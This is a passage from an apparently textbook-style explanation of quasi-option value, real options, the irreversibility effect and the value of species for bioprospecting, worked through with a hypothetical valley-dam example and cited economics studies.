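Whether an analyst should add the 18 in the valley example to the other benefits of preservation, such as fishing and existence value, depends on how the analyst valued waiting. An analyst who used averages valued waiting at 40 and needs to add the 18. If the analyst allowed for the government's later choice, the value of waiting was 58, which already includes the 18, so adding it again would count it twice and give 76.

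When the plant has a 0.3 chance of yielding the medicine, this error is harmless because the government should wait anyway. At a probability of 0.1, building now is worth 50 and waiting is worth 46, but an analyst who adds the quasi-option value of 6 to the 46 gets 52 and wrongly advises waiting.

Fisher and Hanemann disagreed with Myrick Freeman about the sign of quasi-option value, but they agreed with him that it is a result of a well-structured decision analysis, not an input to it. If the analyst has properly accounted for the prospect of learning, quasi-option value, unlike existence value, is not a separate benefit to estimate and add to use value. Fisher and Hanemann still thought correcting for quasi-option value was worthwhile, because analysts so commonly replace uncertain benefits with their averages.

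The OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis also says that quasi-option value is not part of total economic value, though it is often listed there. Economists often use that term for the sum of what a natural place is worth to people, including use values and others such as existence value. The guide quotes a textbook by Freeman and colleagues, who call quasi-option value "a benefit of adopting better decision-making procedures". To calculate it, an analyst has to compare two strategies, one of which already makes the best use of later information, and anyone who can work out that strategy already knows what to do without the calculation.

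Analysts can still use quasi-option value to correct an existing study that relied on averages. It also shows how much the case for waiting depends on research. In the valley example, waiting is worth 8 more than building now if the chemists report and 10 less if they do not, so a government that postpones the dam should make sure their research is funded.

### The value of information

The value of information is how much better the best plan does with the expected information than without it. Conrad (1980), in *Quasi-Option Value and the Expected Value of Information*, equated quasi-option value with this older idea from decision theory. Fisher and Krutilla replied that the two differ in general, using a result that Michael Hanemann later published in *Information and the concept of option value* (1989).

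In the valley example, the government's best plan without information is to build the dam now, which is worth 50. With information, its best plan is to wait, which is worth 58, so the value of information is 8. Quasi-option value is 18, the difference between 58 and the 40 that waiting would be worth if the government learned nothing. But a government that expected to learn nothing would build now, so quasi-option value is a value of information conditional on not having developed the valley.

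| Probability that the plant is useful | Best plan without information | Best plan with information | Value of information | Quasi-option value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | develop, 50 | develop, 50 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.3 | develop, 50 | wait, 58 | 8 | 18 |
| 0.4 | develop, 50 | wait, 64 | 14 | 24 |
| 0.6 | wait, 60 | wait, 76 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.9 | wait, 90 | wait, 94 | 4 | 4 |

At a probability of 0.1, the government builds the dam now regardless of what it expects to learn, so the chemists' findings are worth nothing to it. They would be worth 6 only to a government that had left the valley alone for some other reason. At 0.3 and 0.4, the prospect of information changes the decision, but the government has to give up the early gain of 10 to use it. At 0.6 and 0.9, it would have waited anyway and gives up nothing extra, so the two values are equal. Fisher and Krutilla showed that quasi-option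 value is never the smaller of the two.

This matters when deciding how much to spend on research. Suppose the chemists will study the plant only if the government pays them. Fisher and Hanemann note that information is not worth buying if it costs more than the value of information, which is 8 at a probability of 0.3. A government that relied on the figure of 18 and paid 12 would end up with 46, which is 4 less than if it built the dam at once. If a court had already blocked the dam for the first period, the government would get 40 without the study, and the study would be worth the full 18.

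### The real option

A financial call option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied this idea to business investment in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. A firm that could build a factory holds a real option, because it can choose whether to pay the construction cost and receive the factory. Once the firm builds, it gives up the chance to learn more first, and Dixit and Pindyck count that loss as part of the cost of investing.

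In their main example, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 this year. From next year the price will be either $300 or $100, with equal probability, and will stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building now is worth $600 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price has risen is worth $773, so the right to wait adds $173.

Fisher argued that this amount and quasi-option value are formally equivalent. Dixit and Pindyck subtract the value of the best decision when the firm cannot wait for information from its value when the firm can. Fisher put the environmental quantities into their formula. Write *D* for the value of developing now, *W* for waiting without learning and *L* for waiting with learning. The formula becomes

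max{*D*, *L*} − max{*D*, *W*}

Fisher then cancelled the terms common to both halves, which left *L* − *W*, or quasi-option value. He also argued informally that the right to postpone a decision and the information gained by waiting each have value only because of the other. If the two values were the same, environmental economists could use the large body of results on financial options, which Fisher saw as the main practical benefit. According to *A comment on "An arbitrage-free approach to quasi-option value"*, Coggins and Ramezani had also treated the two as identical in 1998.

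The cancellation works only when waiting is worth more than developing now in both halves of the formula. This holds at a probability of 0.6, where the formula gives 76 − 60 = 16, the same as quasi-option value. At 0.3, developing now is the larger term in the second half, at 50, so the formula gives 58 − 50 = 8, while quasi-option value is 18.

Mensink and Requate (2005) rejected Fisher's claim in *The Dixit–Pindyck and the Arrow–Fisher–Hanemann–Henry option values are not equivalent*. They divided the value of the real option into quasi-option value, which comes from new information, and pure postponement value, which is what the decision-maker gains or loses by acting later without learning anything. In the valley, waiting without learning is worth 40 and developing now is worth 50, so the pure postponement value is −10. Adding this to the quasi-option value of 18 gives a real option value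 of 8. For the widget factory, building a year later, whatever the price, would be worth $545. Quasi-option value is therefore $773 − $545, or about $227 before rounding, and the pure postponement value is −$55.

Postponement can also bring a gain without any learning. Suppose turbines are about to become cheaper, so that building the dam now brings a loss of 5 in the first period instead of a gain of 10. Developing now is then worth 35, waiting without learning 40, and waiting with learning 58. The real option is worth 58 − 35 = 23, of which 18 comes from learning and 5 from cheaper turbines. This is a counterexample to Fisher's informal argument, because the right to postpone would be worth 5 even if the chemists never reported.

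Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, traced the dispute to unstated assumptions. Fisher had implicitly considered a decision-maker who would wait even without expecting to learn. Mensink and Requate had considered one who would invest at once unless they expected to learn. Their case is more interesting because the prospect of learning changes the decision. Fisher published a one-page reply to Mensink and Requate in 2005. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) reports that he conceded the two values are equal only in special cases.

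The same paper describes quasi-option value as the less valuable of two financial options, a call and a put, which is a right to sell at a fixed price. In the valley, one corresponds to the expected loss of 18 from flooding a plant that proves useful. The other corresponds to the expected loss of 28 from keeping a plant that proves useless, a 0.7 probability of losing 40. A government that had to decide the valley's later use without learning whether the plant was useful would choose the use with the smaller expected loss, so learning would let it avoid an expected loss of 18.

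The paper also disputes Hanemann's result that quasi-option value is never smaller than the value of information. When turbines are going to get cheaper, it would compare the quasi-option value of 18 with 23, which is the gain over a government that must build now or never. But Fisher and Krutilla's uninformed government can still build later, so its best plan is worth 40 and the value of information is 18. That equals the quasi-option value, so Hanemann's result holds.

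### Traeger's decision rule

The usual test for a project is its net present value, the value of building it now minus the value of never building it. Keeping the valley for good has a 0.3 chance of yielding 100, so its expected value is 30. Building now is worth 50, so the dam's net present value is 20. An analyst who compared this with the quasi-option value of 18 would wrongly conclude that the government should build now instead of waiting.

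Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, calls the missing part the simple option value. A government that turns the dam down today can still build it later, and being able to do so is worth something even if the government learns nothing. In the valley, the simple option value is 40 − 30 = 10. The government should build now only if the net present value is greater than the sum of quasi-option value and simple option value. Here the net present value is 20 and the sum is 28, so the government should wait.

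Arrow and Fisher's shadow tax leads to the same decision without this extra step, because they compare development with the 40 for waiting, which already allows for building the dam later. The mistake is to combine their correction with a net present value that ignores the later dam.

| Quantity | How to calculate it | Amount in the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Net present value | develop now (50) minus preserve for good (30) | 20 |
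| Simple option value | wait without learning (40) minus preserve for good (30) | 10 |
| Quasi-option value | wait with learning (58) minus wait without learning (40) | 18 |
| Pure postponement value | wait without learning (40) minus develop now (50) | −10 |
| Value of information | best plan with learning (58) minus best plan without it (50) | 8 |
| Value of the real option | best plan with learning (58) minus the better of developing now and preserving for good (50) | 8 |

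The last two amounts are equal because a government that will learn nothing has no reason to delay building the dam. If cheaper turbines were on the way, the two amounts would be 18 and 23.

Traeger's working paper *What's the Option?* (2013) gives an example in which waiting is right even though quasi-option value is less than half the net present value. A project costs 1 and returns either 4 or nothing, with equal probability, so its net present value is 1. Suppose a delay reduces all values by 10 percent. Simple option value is then 0.9 and quasi-option value is 0.45. Their sum exceeds the net present value, so the investor should wait unless delay would reduce values by more than a third.

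Dixit and Pindyck's measure gives a shorter rule, which is to wait if the real option is worth anything. If it is worth nothing, the rule is to build when the net present value is positive and otherwise drop the project. Traeger considers this test more straightforward, but prefers the other two quantities for showing what is at stake. In the valley, for instance, readers cannot tell from the 8 that waiting would be a mistake without the chemists. The 2015 finance paper, however, finds quasi-option value of limited use in applied work.

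### An estimate for perennial corn

Fisher and Hanemann calculated a quasi-option value for the wild Mexican relative of corn in their working paper *Option Value*. They describe the example as partly realistic and partly hypothetical. The realistic part is the American corn market, which they modeled with simplified versions of published supply and demand equations that imply a price of about $2 a bushel. In the best case, a perennial hybrid would cut the lowest price at which farmers would supply any corn from $1.97 to $1.25 a bushel, and producers and consumers together would gain $6.82 billion a year.

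Fisher and Hanemann assumed a 25 percent chance that preservation would bring any benefit and a 90 percent chance that developing the tract would bring a positive one. They set the maximum benefit from development at $7 billion, to be on the same scale as the gain from the corn. Under these assumptions, future benefits averaged $0.763 billion from preservation and $3.111 billion from development.

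Fisher and Hanemann found a quasi-option value of $0.328 billion, so the government should develop the land now only if doing so brings at least that much more in the first period than preservation does. An analyst using averages would instead expect the government to develop the land eventually, and so would recommend developing it now for any early gain.

The example shows that an analyst can carry out the calculation, but the result is poor evidence about the real tract. A benefit of up to $7 billion is hard to believe for remote mountain land, and the estimate depends heavily on the chance of a useful hybrid. At 10 percent, with everything else unchanged, the same method gives about $0.15 billion. Fisher and Hanemann also admit to "cheating", since botanists had already found the grass. They suggest reading the figure as the value in 1976, the year before the discovery. In a real decision,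 researchers would have to survey what lives in the area and guess the chance that any of it would prove useful.

They also suggested surveying the official in charge. The survey could ask how much the official would pay to receive information about future benefits before the later decision, assuming nobody develops the land in the meantime. That assumption makes the answer a quasi-option value. The official might name a different sum if asked how much compensation would make up for not having the information, because money may not be a perfect substitute for it.

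### Official guidance and practice

The OECD's guide advises analysts to draw a decision tree with branches for developing now, preserving for good, and waiting to learn what the forest is worth. It defines quasi-option value as the value of waiting minus the value of the better immediate commitment. This is Dixit and Pindyck's measure, and it equals 8 for the valley. The guide cites Traeger on the difference between the two concepts, but its conclusion describes them as the same.

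The choice of definition can change a decision. An analyst who took the 8 from the guide's formula and used it as Arrow and Fisher's shadow tax would reduce the value of development from 50 to 42. That is still more than the 40 for waiting, so the analyst would recommend flooding the valley. Working through the whole tree avoids this problem because it compares 58 with 50 directly.

According to the guide, the size of quasi-option value matters less than whether allowing for delay changes the decision. The guide also reports that environmental estimates are much harder to find than financial ones, and describes only a handful. Some come from surveys of the public. Corrigan and colleagues asked 158 people about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa, and estimated how much less they would pay for an immediate improvement because it meant giving up a year of learning. The reduction was more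 than 75 percent of what they would pay on average. In Sardinia, Strazzera and colleagues found that people would pay considerably more for wetland projects that avoided irreversible steps while research continued. Both studies measure what people say they would pay, which may differ from the gain to a planner who chooses well.

A 2002 study by Bulte and colleagues, on tropical forest in Costa Rica, was closer to the original problem. They found that uncertainty about the forest's value justified conserving more of it. But quasi-option value affected the result considerably less than two conventional questions: how much to count benefits to the rest of the world, and how fast the forest's value will rise as forest becomes scarcer. An earlier study by Albers and colleagues suggests the same, though according to the guide there is too little evidence to say whether this holds generally.

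## When irreversibility and learning do not favour preservation

In the valley example, waiting is worth 58 and building the dam at once is worth 50. The 58 depends on the assumptions that the government loses only the early gain from the dam by leaving the valley alone, that the chemists report whether or not anyone builds, that the government floods the whole valley or none of it, and that a later government acts on what the chemists find. If one of these fails, the prospect of learning may not favour preservation, and may even count against it.

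### When protection is irreversible too

A rare plant may die out even if nobody builds a dam. Suppose the government must also pay for wardens and for moving cattle off the banks to protect it. This is a sunk cost, because the government cannot recover the money if it later floods the valley. Waiting is then worth 58 minus the sunk cost, so building at once is better if that cost is above 8. In that case, quasi-option value is still 18, because the chemists' report is as useful as before, but the lost early gain of 10 and the cost of protection together exceed it.

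A cost is much less of an obstacle if the government can recover it. If it bought the land around the rapids and could resell it at full price before flooding, it would bear the cost only in the three cases out of ten in which it kept the valley. It could then pay almost 27 before building at once became the better choice.

*Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) argues that most environmental policies involve both irreversible environmental damage and spending that cannot be recovered. If a government sets a lax limit on a long-lived pollutant that proves less harmful than expected, it can relax the limit further. If the pollutant proves more harmful, the pollution already released will remain. The government would regret the lax limit only in the second case, and that possibility favours acting early. However, a strict limit might force power companies to install expensive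 equipment. The government would regret that limit only if the equipment turned out to be unnecessary, and that possibility favours delay.

Sunk costs can delay a policy considerably. Pindyck's *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (1998) gives a numerical example. A country emits 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year, and 2 percent of the accumulated stock disappears annually. Each ton in the stock now does $20 of harm a year, but this figure changes unpredictably, typically by about 20 percent a year. Ending emissions permanently would cost $2 billion, all of it sunk. At a 4 percent discount rate, the policy would be worth adopting once the harm reached $16 a ton if there were no uncertainty, but uncertainty raises the threshold to $32. At $20, ending emissions immediately would bring a net gain of about $0.5 billion, but the option to end them later is worth $0.78 billion,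 so the country should wait.

Pollution is also partly irreversible in this example, since most of it stays for decades. The sunk cost matters more because adopting the policy commits the country to the whole $2 billion at once, while a year's delay adds only a year's emissions.

Charles Kolstad's *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (1996) studied the same conflict for greenhouse gases. It showed that a country expecting to learn more might emit less today, to avoid lasting damage, or might invest less in pollution control, to avoid wasting money on equipment. Pindyck reports that the net effect depends on how fast the gases decay, how fast the equipment wears out, and how much benefit the country expects from cutting emissions.

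Kolstad then adapted a well-known model of the climate and the economy to find the best policy over twenty ten-year periods. Only the irreversibility of the equipment made a difference, so the prospect of learning justified weaker controls in the near term. Temperatures respond slowly enough in the model that a country can always adjust later by emitting a little less. Anthony Fisher, who had proved the original result with Arrow, reached a similar conclusion with Urvashi Narain in 2003, finding that sunk investment had a much larger effect than the persistence of the gases.

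These results come from models without catastrophes. Pindyck describes a model by Clarke and Reed in which a disaster permanently reduces welfare to zero. If the chance of disaster does not depend on pollution, people should pollute more now, because they may not live to suffer the consequences. If the chance rises steeply with accumulated pollution, they should pollute less. Pindyck concluded that research had not settled whether to act on climate change quickly or slowly, because nobody had good evidence on how likely a catastrophe was.

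How much of this applies to species depends on how quickly the loss happens. A reservoir that covers the only site of a plant destroys the population within months, so the government has no chance to limit the loss by flooding less the next year. Clearing a large forest over fifty years is more like the climate case, at least at first. As a population shrinks, however, one bad year may wipe it out. Pindyck notes that larger random swings in a fish stock can justify either a bigger or a smaller catch, but justify a smaller one as extinction becomes a real possibility.

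A government can also reduce the sunk cost of protection. Kolstad's *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it is more flexible. Similarly, a government unsure about the valley could lease the surrounding land for ten years instead of compensating its owners permanently.

*Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) gives a correction that applies whether protecting or failing to protect is irreversible. Its example is a polluted lake whose trout may never recover, so the irreversible mistake is failing to act. The analyst calculates what later information would be worth if the authority controls pollution now, and subtracts what it would be worth if the authority does not. In the valley example, later information is worth 18 if the valley is intact and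 nothing if it has been flooded. Where protection also limits what people can do later, the difference may be small or negative.

### When only development brings knowledge

Fisher and Hanemann rejected the claim about the sign of quasi-option value in Myrick Freeman's 1984 article, but they accepted an objection it also raised. Freeman considered a case of active learning, in which some development must take place before anyone can learn anything. If the government can learn about the valley only by building, it learns nothing by waiting. Waiting is then worth 40, as it was for an analyst who relied on averages, and building at once is worth 50. J. R. Miller and Frank Lad independently made the same point that year.

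Fisher and Hanemann replied that the objection applies mainly when people are uncertain about the benefits of development, as with offshore oil. In the conservation cases that economists had in mind, people were uncertain about the value of what development would destroy. A proposal to develop a place may well prompt research into that value, but the knowledge comes from the research rather than from the development itself.

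Fisher and Hanemann also argued that active learning does not necessarily justify the whole project. Freeman had assumed that any development, however small, would reveal everything. Suppose this is true of the valley, and that the government can develop part of it, with all gains proportional to the area. Developing 5 percent brings an early gain of 0.5. If the plant proves useful, the government keeps the other 95 percent, and the whole valley yields 97 in the second period. Otherwise the government develops the rest and gets 40. This plan is worth 57.6, far more than building the whole dam.

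If learning is slower, the best trial is larger. Suppose the chance of learning what the plant is worth equals the share of the valley developed. The best plan is to develop about 78 percent of the valley, which is worth 50.9, only slightly more than developing all of it. Fisher and Hanemann therefore thought the policy depends on how quickly the returns to further development diminish. A partial trial is impossible if the plant grows in one set of rapids and the reservoir would cover all of them.

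Another example comes from climate policy, where Pindyck reports that David Kelly and Kolstad found a possible reason to emit more greenhouse gas now, because higher concentrations would reveal more about how the climate responds. This is like destroying some of a plant species to learn what it is worth. Such an experiment makes sense only if it leaves enough to act on the result.

### When planners can choose how much to develop

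Arrow and Fisher's proof covers a choice between developing everything and developing nothing. Larry Epstein asked what happens when the first step can be of any size. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, considers a planner who chooses an amount *x*₁ now, receives some information, and then chooses *x*₂ from the options that *x*₁ has left open. Write *θ* for the unknown facts, *π* for the probabilities that the planner assigns to them after the news, and *U* for the total benefit. The best result the planner can expect after the news is

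*J*(*x*₁, *π*) = max over the available *x*₂ of E[*U*(*x*₁, *x*₂, *θ*) | *π*]

Epstein's condition concerns the slope ∂*J*/∂*x*₁, which is the change in this result from a small increase in the first step. If the slope is a convex function of the probabilities *π*, the prospect of better information raises the planner's choice of *x*₁ or leaves it unchanged. If it is concave, the prospect lowers *x*₁ or leaves it unchanged. If it is neither, some improvements in information raise *x*₁ and others lower it.

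The reasoning again relies on Jensen's inequality. Better information moves the planner's probabilities further towards certainty in one direction or the other, but leaves their average unchanged. Spreading the probabilities out raises the average of a convex function of them and lowers the average of a concave one. Irreversibility does not appear in the condition, so the planner still has to know whether a larger or a smaller *x*₁ keeps more options open.

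The result favours preservation in one of Epstein's applications. A planner can pave farmland for highways now or later but can never turn a highway back into a farm. Let *x*₁ be the farmland left after the first period. An extra hectare is worth nothing later if the news leads the planner to pave it anyway, and is worth its full advantage if the news favours farming. The slope in *x*₁, which is the expected later value of that hectare, stays at zero and then rises as farming becomes more likely to be favoured, so it is convex in the probabilities. A planner who expects better information therefore leaves more farmland unpaved.

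Another application gives a different result. Someone divides her wealth among three periods and learns, before the second, something about the return on whatever she then saves. Spending is irreversible, so she might be expected to save more in the first period and keep her options open. But better information also means that her later money will go further, and she can then afford to spend more now. Suppose she has 100, her first savings keep their value, and her second savings will be either multiplied or divided by four, with equal probability. Epstein's formula gives these amounts for her first-period savings, if she values all periods equally:

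| Relative risk aversion | Saved if she will learn nothing | Saved if she will learn the return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.9 | 73.8 |
| 1 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 2 | 71.1 | 70.3 |

In this model, relative risk aversion measures how much she dislikes both risk and uneven spending over time. When it is above 1, the prospect of learning leads her to spend more now. The same arithmetic would apply to a village that lived by cutting timber whose value might rise or fall sharply. If the villagers needed a steady income badly enough, expecting better information could lead them to cut more trees today. The effects in the table are small, but the last one has the opposite sign from what Henry's result predicts.

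Some economists had argued that the prospect of better information about climate change justifies larger cuts in emissions today. *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (Ulph and Ulph, 1997) showed that even the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither of Epstein's conditions, so his theorem cannot establish whether they were right.

An invented example shows why learning may justify higher emissions. A country would emit 100 tons in each of two periods if the pollutant were harmless. The benefit of emitting a ton falls steadily from $1 for the first ton in a period to nothing for the hundredth. The pollutant never disappears, and is equally likely to be harmless or harmful. If it is harmful, each further ton does 2 cents of damage for every ton already in the air. A country that will learn nothing should emit about 33 tons in each period. A country that will learn the truth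 before the second period should emit 50 tons in the first, then stop if the pollutant is harmful or emit 100 tons if it is harmless.

The country in this example cannot remove any of the pollutant, but the prospect of learning still raises its first-period emissions by half. If it learns that the pollutant is harmful, it can stop emitting, which leaves a stock of 50 tons instead of the 67 it would have without learning. Pindyck explains that when costs and benefits are linear, the irreversibility of emissions matters only if people might later want negative emissions. In the example, the slope in Epstein's condition curves one way while later emissions can still fall and the other way once they reach zero.

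Ulph and Ulph derived a different condition under which the irreversibility effect holds. In a working-paper version, they also added learning to an empirical climate model by David Maddison. For most of the values they tried, the country in the model should cut emissions less today if it expects to learn more about the damage.

Urvashi Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argued in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that economists had become too pessimistic about the irreversibility effect. They re-examined another of Epstein's applications, in which a firm buys machinery before it knows the price of its product and hires workers after learning more. Epstein had found that better information could lead the firm to buy either more or less machinery. Narain and colleagues pointed out that either choice may be the flexible one. A firm with few machines can still expand by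 hiring if workers can easily replace machines, but otherwise it needs plenty of machines to be able to expand. When they measured flexibility by the range of output the firm could still choose, better information always led the firm towards the more flexible position.

Part of this wider scope comes from a wider definition of flexibility, which makes no difference to the valley, since leaving it intact is the flexible choice on any definition. Narain and colleagues also disputed a condition in *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000), which examines a good whose consumption may do damage later. For small risks, expected scientific progress reduces consumption today if people's prudence, meaning how strongly uncertainty makes them save, is more than twice their aversion to risk. Gollier and colleagues presented this condition as necessary, while Narain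 and colleagues held that it is only sufficient. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because a condition that is necessary for the result to hold for every possible kind of news may be unnecessary for one particular kind.

Narain and colleagues accepted that the irreversibility effect fails in the savings example. In their simulations, which separated dislike of risk from dislike of uneven consumption, the effect failed only when people were unwilling to shift consumption between periods, regardless of how they felt about risk. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports the same exception, and adds that the effect holds if information is worth more to a decision-maker who has more flexibility. The savings problem does not arise for a government that adds up discounted benefits over the years, but it may for people who depend on a forest for this year's food.

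These complications concern how much habitat to clear. Epstein confirmed that the original result holds for any form of benefits when there are only two options and one is completely irreversible. Whether to destroy the last population of a plant is a choice of that kind, provided that gaining the knowledge doesn't require destroying it.

### When nobody acts on what they learn

In the laboratory study *Experimental evidence on the irreversibility effect*, Alexandra Rauchs and Marc Willinger found that people kept more options open when they expected to learn more. But the experiment guaranteed that the subjects would be free to use the information when it came. A government that spares a valley usually has no such guarantee, because its successors will make the later decision.

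Suppose that if the chemists report that the plant is valuable, the later government listens only with probability *q* and otherwise builds the dam as planned. Waiting is then worth 40 + 18*q*, which is better than building now only if *q* is above 5/9, or about 56 percent. The government may also fail to act on bad news. If the valley becomes a park that no politician dares to abolish, it may stay a park even after the plant has proved useless. If *q* is now the probability that the government acts on the bad news, waiting is worth 30 + 28*q* and is better than building now only if *q* is above about 71 percent.

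The value of waiting also depends on when the failures happen. Suppose a later government acts as it should in eight cases out of ten. If its failures are unrelated to what the chemists find, waiting is worth 54.4. If they all occur when the plant is valuable, perhaps because the same companies want both the plant and the power, waiting is worth only 46, and the government should build now.

Philosophers have disputed this point about human survival. Nick Bostrom argued in 2013 that people who are deeply uncertain about their ultimate aims should preserve humanity's ability to recognise what is valuable and steer the future accordingly. On this view, preventing extinction has great option value. William MacAskill added in 2014 that if humanity survives, it can always choose to die out later, or at least to reduce its numbers. Option value here means the value of leaving a decision to better-informed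 successors, which is close to quasi-option value.

*Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, an excerpt from a master's thesis in philosophy, accepts that the future is uncertain and that extinction is almost certainly irreversible. Another intelligent species might evolve while the Earth remains habitable, but nobody could choose that outcome after learning more. The thesis questions whether later generations would use the choice well. They would need the coordination and technology to change the course of history, and the motivation to change it for the good of everyone. If they lacked either the ability or the motivation, leaving them the choice would achieve nothing.

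If they had both, the future would probably be good already, and they would have little reason to end it. The thesis credits this step to an earlier article by Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz. In most of the terrible futures people worry about, humanity is powerful but unwise or divided, and would not calmly decide to stop. So the option would be available mainly in futures where nobody needed it, much as the later government in the last version of the valley example failed only when the plant was valuable.

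The thesis allows for exceptions. A wise humanity might find reason to expect that the world would be better without humans, or a small altruistic group might be able to cause extinction but unable to improve the future in any other way. The thesis also warns that a small group might end a good future.

The objection is stronger against MacAskill's claim than against Bostrom's. Wise and capable descendants might rarely need the option of extinction, but they could still learn how to make a good future better, and Bostrom's argument includes the value of being able to do that. Someone who expects the future to be good also has a reason to prevent extinction that does not depend on option value. The objection rules out the argument that survival is always a safe choice because later generations can always reverse it.

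## What the chance that a species proves useful is worth

In the valley example, the plant had a 0.3 chance of yielding a medicine worth $100 million. The decision depended on both figures, which were hypothetical. Economists looking for realistic figures have mainly studied drug research, estimating what a company would pay to keep one more species, or one more hectare of its habitat, available for testing. Two well-known estimates for the same part of western Ecuador are $21 and $9,177 a hectare.

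### Perennial corn since its discovery

Fisher and Krutilla thought that a perennial hybrid of corn and its wild Mexican relative might save about $4 billion a year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a permanent saving of that size would be worth $80 billion. Even a 1 percent chance of obtaining it twenty years from now would be worth about $300 million today.

So far there has been no saving. Botanists named the grass *Zea diploperennis* in 1979, and in 1987 Mexico protected the mountains where it grows as the Sierra de Manantlán Biosphere Reserve. Breeders have crossed the grass with corn and found that it resists several viruses that attack the crop. But nobody has bred a perennial corn that yields well enough to replace the annual kind, so American farmers still sow corn every spring. Preserving the grass may still have been worthwhile, since a gamble with one chance in a hundred can be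 worth taking even though it usually fails, and breeders can keep trying.

The grass is unusual in having hardly any substitutes for a breeder who wanted the perennial trait. The only other perennial species botanists knew of in the same genus has twice as many chromosomes as corn and rarely produces fertile offspring with it. A chemist looking for a new drug, by contrast, can choose among hundreds of thousands of plants.

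### What one more species adds to a search

*Investments in Biodiversity Prospecting and Incentives for Conservation* (Simpson and Sedjo, 1996) gives a simple model of the value of what economists call the marginal species, which is one more species added to those already available for study. A researcher tests species one at a time for a particular product, such as a cure for a disease. Each species has the same probability *p* of containing it, independently of the others. The first success brings a payoff of *R* and ends the search, because a second source of the same product adds no value.

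If tests are free and instant, the first species is worth *pR*. The second matters only if the first fails, which has a probability of 1 − *p*, so it adds *p*(1 − *p*)*R*. By the same reasoning, the next species after *n* others adds

*p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ*R*

If a success pays $100 million and each species has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, the first species is worth $1,000. The chance that 500,000 species all fail is about 0.7 percent, so one more species after them is worth about $7. The table shows how this changes with the probability of success.

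| Chance that a species succeeds | Value of the first species | Chance that 500,000 others all fail | Value of the next species |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | $10 | 95% | $9.50 |
| 1 in 1 million | $100 | 61% | $61 |
| 1 in 500,000 | $200 | 37% | $74 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1,000 | 0.7% | $7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

The next species is worth little if success is very rare, because it will almost certainly fail, and also if success is common, because some other species will almost certainly have succeeded already. Resources for the Future's *Biodiversity Prospecting*, an article for general readers, illustrates the second case with caffeine, which both tea and coffee contain. The formula's value is highest when *p* is 1/(*n* + 1), at roughly *R* divided by 2.72*n*. With these figures, the next species is worth at most about $74 to a single search, whatever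 its chance of success.

That applies to one species, and all of them together could still be very valuable. If each species has a 1 in 100,000 chance of proving useful, 500,000 species are worth over $99 million to the search, or about $199 each on average. Simpson and Sedjo compare this to the puzzle of why water costs less than diamonds. People could not live without water, but they have so much of it that another bucket is worth very little. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Trouble with Ecosystem Services* applies the same reasoning to countries, arguing that nobody would pay much for samples from Costa Rica if Nicaragua or Bolivia could supply equally promising ones.

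Substitutes can also reverse the decision about the valley. Suppose a plant growing elsewhere has an independent 0.3 chance of yielding the same medicine. The valley plant then makes a difference only if it succeeds and the other fails, which has a probability of 0.21. Leaving out the medicine that the other plant may supply in any case, waiting is worth 0.21 × 100 + 0.79 × 40 = $52.6 million, only slightly more than the $50 million from building the dam at once. With two such plants elsewhere, the probability falls to 0.147 and waiting is worth $48.8 million, so the government should build.

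### From species to hectares

Companies and governments buy land rather than species, so we next need to work out what a hectare of habitat contributes. Simpson, Sedjo and Reid (1996), in *Valuing Biodiversity for Use in Pharmaceutical Research*, calculated an upper limit on that contribution. Costello and Ward (2007), in *Search, bioprospecting, and biodiversity conservation*, list the assumptions behind the limit, so readers can follow the calculation for western Ecuador.

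A successful drug brings in $450 million, and each test costs $3,600. With a success rate of 12 in a million, a test returns $5,400 on average, for an expected profit of $1,800. There are 250,000 plant species, and the chance that none of them succeeds is about 5 percent, so the marginal species is worth about $90 to one search. Companies begin between ten and eleven searches a year, which at a discount rate of 10 percent raises the value of the species to about $9,400.

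A hectare protects only a small fraction of a species. Biologists find that the number of species in a region rises with its area, but much more slowly. Simpson and colleagues assumed that losing 1 percent of the remaining habitat eliminates about a quarter of 1 percent of the species in it. Western Ecuador has 8.75 plant species found nowhere else for every 1,000 hectares, so protecting one more hectare saves about 0.0022 of a species. At $9,400 per species, that is worth about $21. In regions with fewer unique species per hectare, the same method gives only pennies.

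Simpson and colleagues chose the success rate that makes the marginal species as valuable as possible, rather than taking a rate from laboratory records, so they could call the result an upper limit. If the rate were twice as high, a hectare in western Ecuador would be worth about $4, because other species would more often supply the drug first. If it were 8 in a million, a test would only just cover its cost, and the land would be worth nothing to a drug company.

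The limit depends on the calculation's other assumptions, particularly the payoff. The $450 million is what a company earns, but Simpson and Sedjo point out that patients also gain more from a new drug than they pay for it. If the total gain were ten times the company's earnings, with everything else unchanged, the formula would give about $580 a hectare. A government acting for patients has reason to use the larger payoff, but doing so would not change what a company is willing to pay for land.

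Some conservationists hoped that investment in bioprospecting, the search for useful products in wild species, would raise these values. Simpson and Sedjo considered a company that can pay for faster testing. The marginal species is then tested sooner, which makes it worth more. But if faster testing were worth much, the company would already have bought the extra capacity for its own profit. If it is worth little, a subsidy for laboratories mostly pays for tests that protect no land, so Simpson and Sedjo suggest paying for conservation directly.

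### Searching with clues

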